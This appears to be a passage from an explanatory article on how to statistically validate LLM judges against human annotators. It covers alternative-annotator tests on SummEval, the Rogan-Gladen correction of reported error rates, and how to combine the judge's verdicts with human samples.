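Suppose that on 100 summaries, the judge is closer on 10, the absent expert is closer on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.85 and the expert's is 0.90. An allowance of 0.2 lowers the share the judge has to beat from 0.90 to 0.70, and the judge clearly beats it. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge has to beat 0.80, and its lead of 0.05 could be chance. A judge can therefore win against an expert who did slightly better, depending on how much accuracy the testers are willing to trade for lower cost.

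### Results on summaries

Calderon and colleagues tested six models against the three experts who rated SummEval's summaries, with all four qualities combined. No model beat any expert when the prompt had no worked examples. The researchers then tried other prompts with four of the models, on random samples of 100 items. The table shows the average share of experts that each judge beat.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Four worked examples | Reasoning first |
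|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

Reasoning brought three of the four judges closer to the experts. GPT-4o, for example, was at least as close to the other experts as the absent expert was on 67% of items, up from 49%, but this was still far too low to pass. Across the five datasets in this experiment, asking for reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases.

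The worked examples may have helped mainly by showing the judges which scores experts tend to give. The experts gave consistency a score of 5 in 89% of cases, while most of the models did so in only about 30%.

This imbalance also let a poor judge, Mistral 7B, pass on consistency by giving nearly everything a 5. It was the only model to pass on that quality, and was at least as close as the absent expert on 87% of items, against about 45% for the others. Over all four qualities, its ratings had a Pearson correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels, which here are the few flawed summaries.

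### Why passing does not establish accuracy

The test uses the annotators' answers as its standard, so it rewards a judge for repeating their mistakes. Suppose all three annotators pass a summary that left out the words "half of". A judge that also passes it ties with each of them, while a judge that catches the error loses to all three. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority answer, even when the majority is wrong.

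Weak annotators also make the result less meaningful because, when they disagree a lot, even a mediocre judge may represent the group as well as one of them does. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how much the annotators agree, and using a smaller allowance and more items when agreement is low.

Passing the test is better evidence when the annotators are mostly right. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) checked this with a newer version of the test, using photographs with known labels, where the average annotator was 94% accurate. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the annotators, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people have less opportunity to make the same mistake as each other when recognising a cat in a photograph than when looking for a wrong detail in a long article.

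### When few summaries have more than one label

The original test needs the same annotators to label the same items, which often isn't practical. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet its requirements. Their AltRA-Test still needs at least three labels per item, but any three people can supply them. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one label with the judge's. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement, measured as 1 − Krippendorff's alpha, by no more than a set limit, which is 10% by default.

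On SummEval, the experts' alpha was 0.60, so the largest acceptable drop was 0.04. With reasoning prompts, substituting Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65, while substituting GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54. Reasoning made little difference overall. Across 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 35.3% passed with a reasoning prompt and 37.3% with a plain one. Choosing the best of up to five prompts for each combination raised the pass rate to 47.3%, but some of that gain may be luck, because the same items were used to choose the prompts and to test the judges.

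Many projects have even less overlap. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to disagreement, one expert labelled 320 replies and another labelled 100 of them. On one question, the judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.54. A kappa based on 100 items can easily be off by 0.15, so the judge could be noticeably worse than a second expert despite the similar scores.

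When the number of labels is limited, evaluators must choose between labelling more summaries and labelling each one several times. Suppose one judge catches 70% of inconsistent summaries and another catches 60%, and their errors are independent. In a test with 50 inconsistent summaries, the worse judge will catch at least as many as the better one about one time in six. With 150, this happens about one time in 25. If single labels are accurate, it is therefore better to label 150 summaries once each than 50 summaries three times each. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) mentions a similar theoretical result, which holds for large labelling budgets and under particular assumptions.

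Labeling more summaries doesn't remove errors that the annotators share with the worse judge. A sensible compromise is to label most summaries once, then add a second label wherever the first disagrees with the judge and for a random sample of the cases where they agree.

### Correcting the error rate a judge reports

An imperfect judge will usually report the wrong share of inconsistent summaries, even if testers know exactly how often it errs. Let sensitivity be the share of inconsistent summaries it catches and specificity the share of consistent ones it passes. The judge flags some summaries correctly and others by mistake:

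flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model judges:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge in the 1,000-summary example has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. If it flags 10.5% of a new batch, the estimate is

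(0.105 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.055 / 0.55 = 10%

The estimate is sensitive to small errors in specificity because most summaries are consistent. If the 95% specificity was measured on 100 consistent summaries, the true value could be between about 89% and 98%, and the estimated error rate could be anywhere from below zero to 14%. With 900 consistent summaries, the range for the error rate narrows to about 8% to 12%. Both ranges ignore uncertainty about sensitivity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula for comments on scientific papers, accounted for all these uncertainties by resampling the papers and both rates 10,000 times.

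The formula can also give an impossible answer when a batch has very few flags. If this judge flags 3% of the summaries, less than its false-alarm rate of 5%, the formula gives −3.6%. If a judge flags nothing, people have to label some of the batch to find out how many errors it contains, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues from its tests of automated customer transactions.

Sensitivity and the flagged rate must also be measured on the same unit, either sentences or whole summaries. If a judge catches 60% of bad sentences and its misses are independent, it will catch 84% of summaries with two bad sentences (1 − 0.4²). Using the 60% figure for whole summaries would then overestimate their error rate.

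### When the new summaries are different

The correction assumes that the judge errs as often on the new summaries as it did in the test. The table shows the effect of still using 0.60 and 0.95 when the judge performs differently on the new summaries.

| New summaries | Actual sensitivity | Actual specificity | True rate | Flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in the test | 60% | 95% | 10% | 10.5% | 10% |
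| Subtler errors | 40% | 95% | 10% | 8.5% | 6.4% |
| Freer wording | 60% | 85% | 10% | 19.5% | 26.4% |

This can reverse a comparison between summarisers, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes. Suppose a second summariser makes subtler errors, and 15% of its summaries are inconsistent. If the judge flags 10.25% of the summaries overall, the corrected estimate is 9.5%. This summariser then looks slightly better than one with a true error rate of 10%.

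Errors in the human labels also carry over into the correction. Suppose 1,000 test summaries include 100 inconsistent ones. The judge misses 40 of these, and the annotators miss 20 of the same 40. The labels then show only 80 inconsistent summaries, and the judge's sensitivity appears to be 75% instead of 60%. The formula estimates that 8% of the summaries are inconsistent, which matches the annotators' labels but not the true rate of 10%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to adjust for known human error rates, but only if people and the judge make their errors independently.

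A safer method is to have people label a random sample of the new summaries. The estimate then starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unusual sample:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged rate in whole batch − flagged rate in sample)

Here λ is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find errors in 12% of 200 sampled summaries. The judge flags 12.5% of the sample but 10.5% of the whole batch, so the sample probably has a slightly higher error rate than the batch. With λ at 0.5, the estimated error rate for the batch falls from 12% to 11%.

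This method doesn't require the judge's error rates to stay the same, but the judge may add little precision. With a sensitivity of 0.60, a specificity of 0.95 and a true error rate of 10%, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and correct labels is about 0.29. The 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts would then give about the same precision as 280 human labels alone. If the sensitivity drops to 0.40, the squared correlation falls to 0.14. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises researchers to improve the judge or use only the human labels when the squared correlation is below 0.2.
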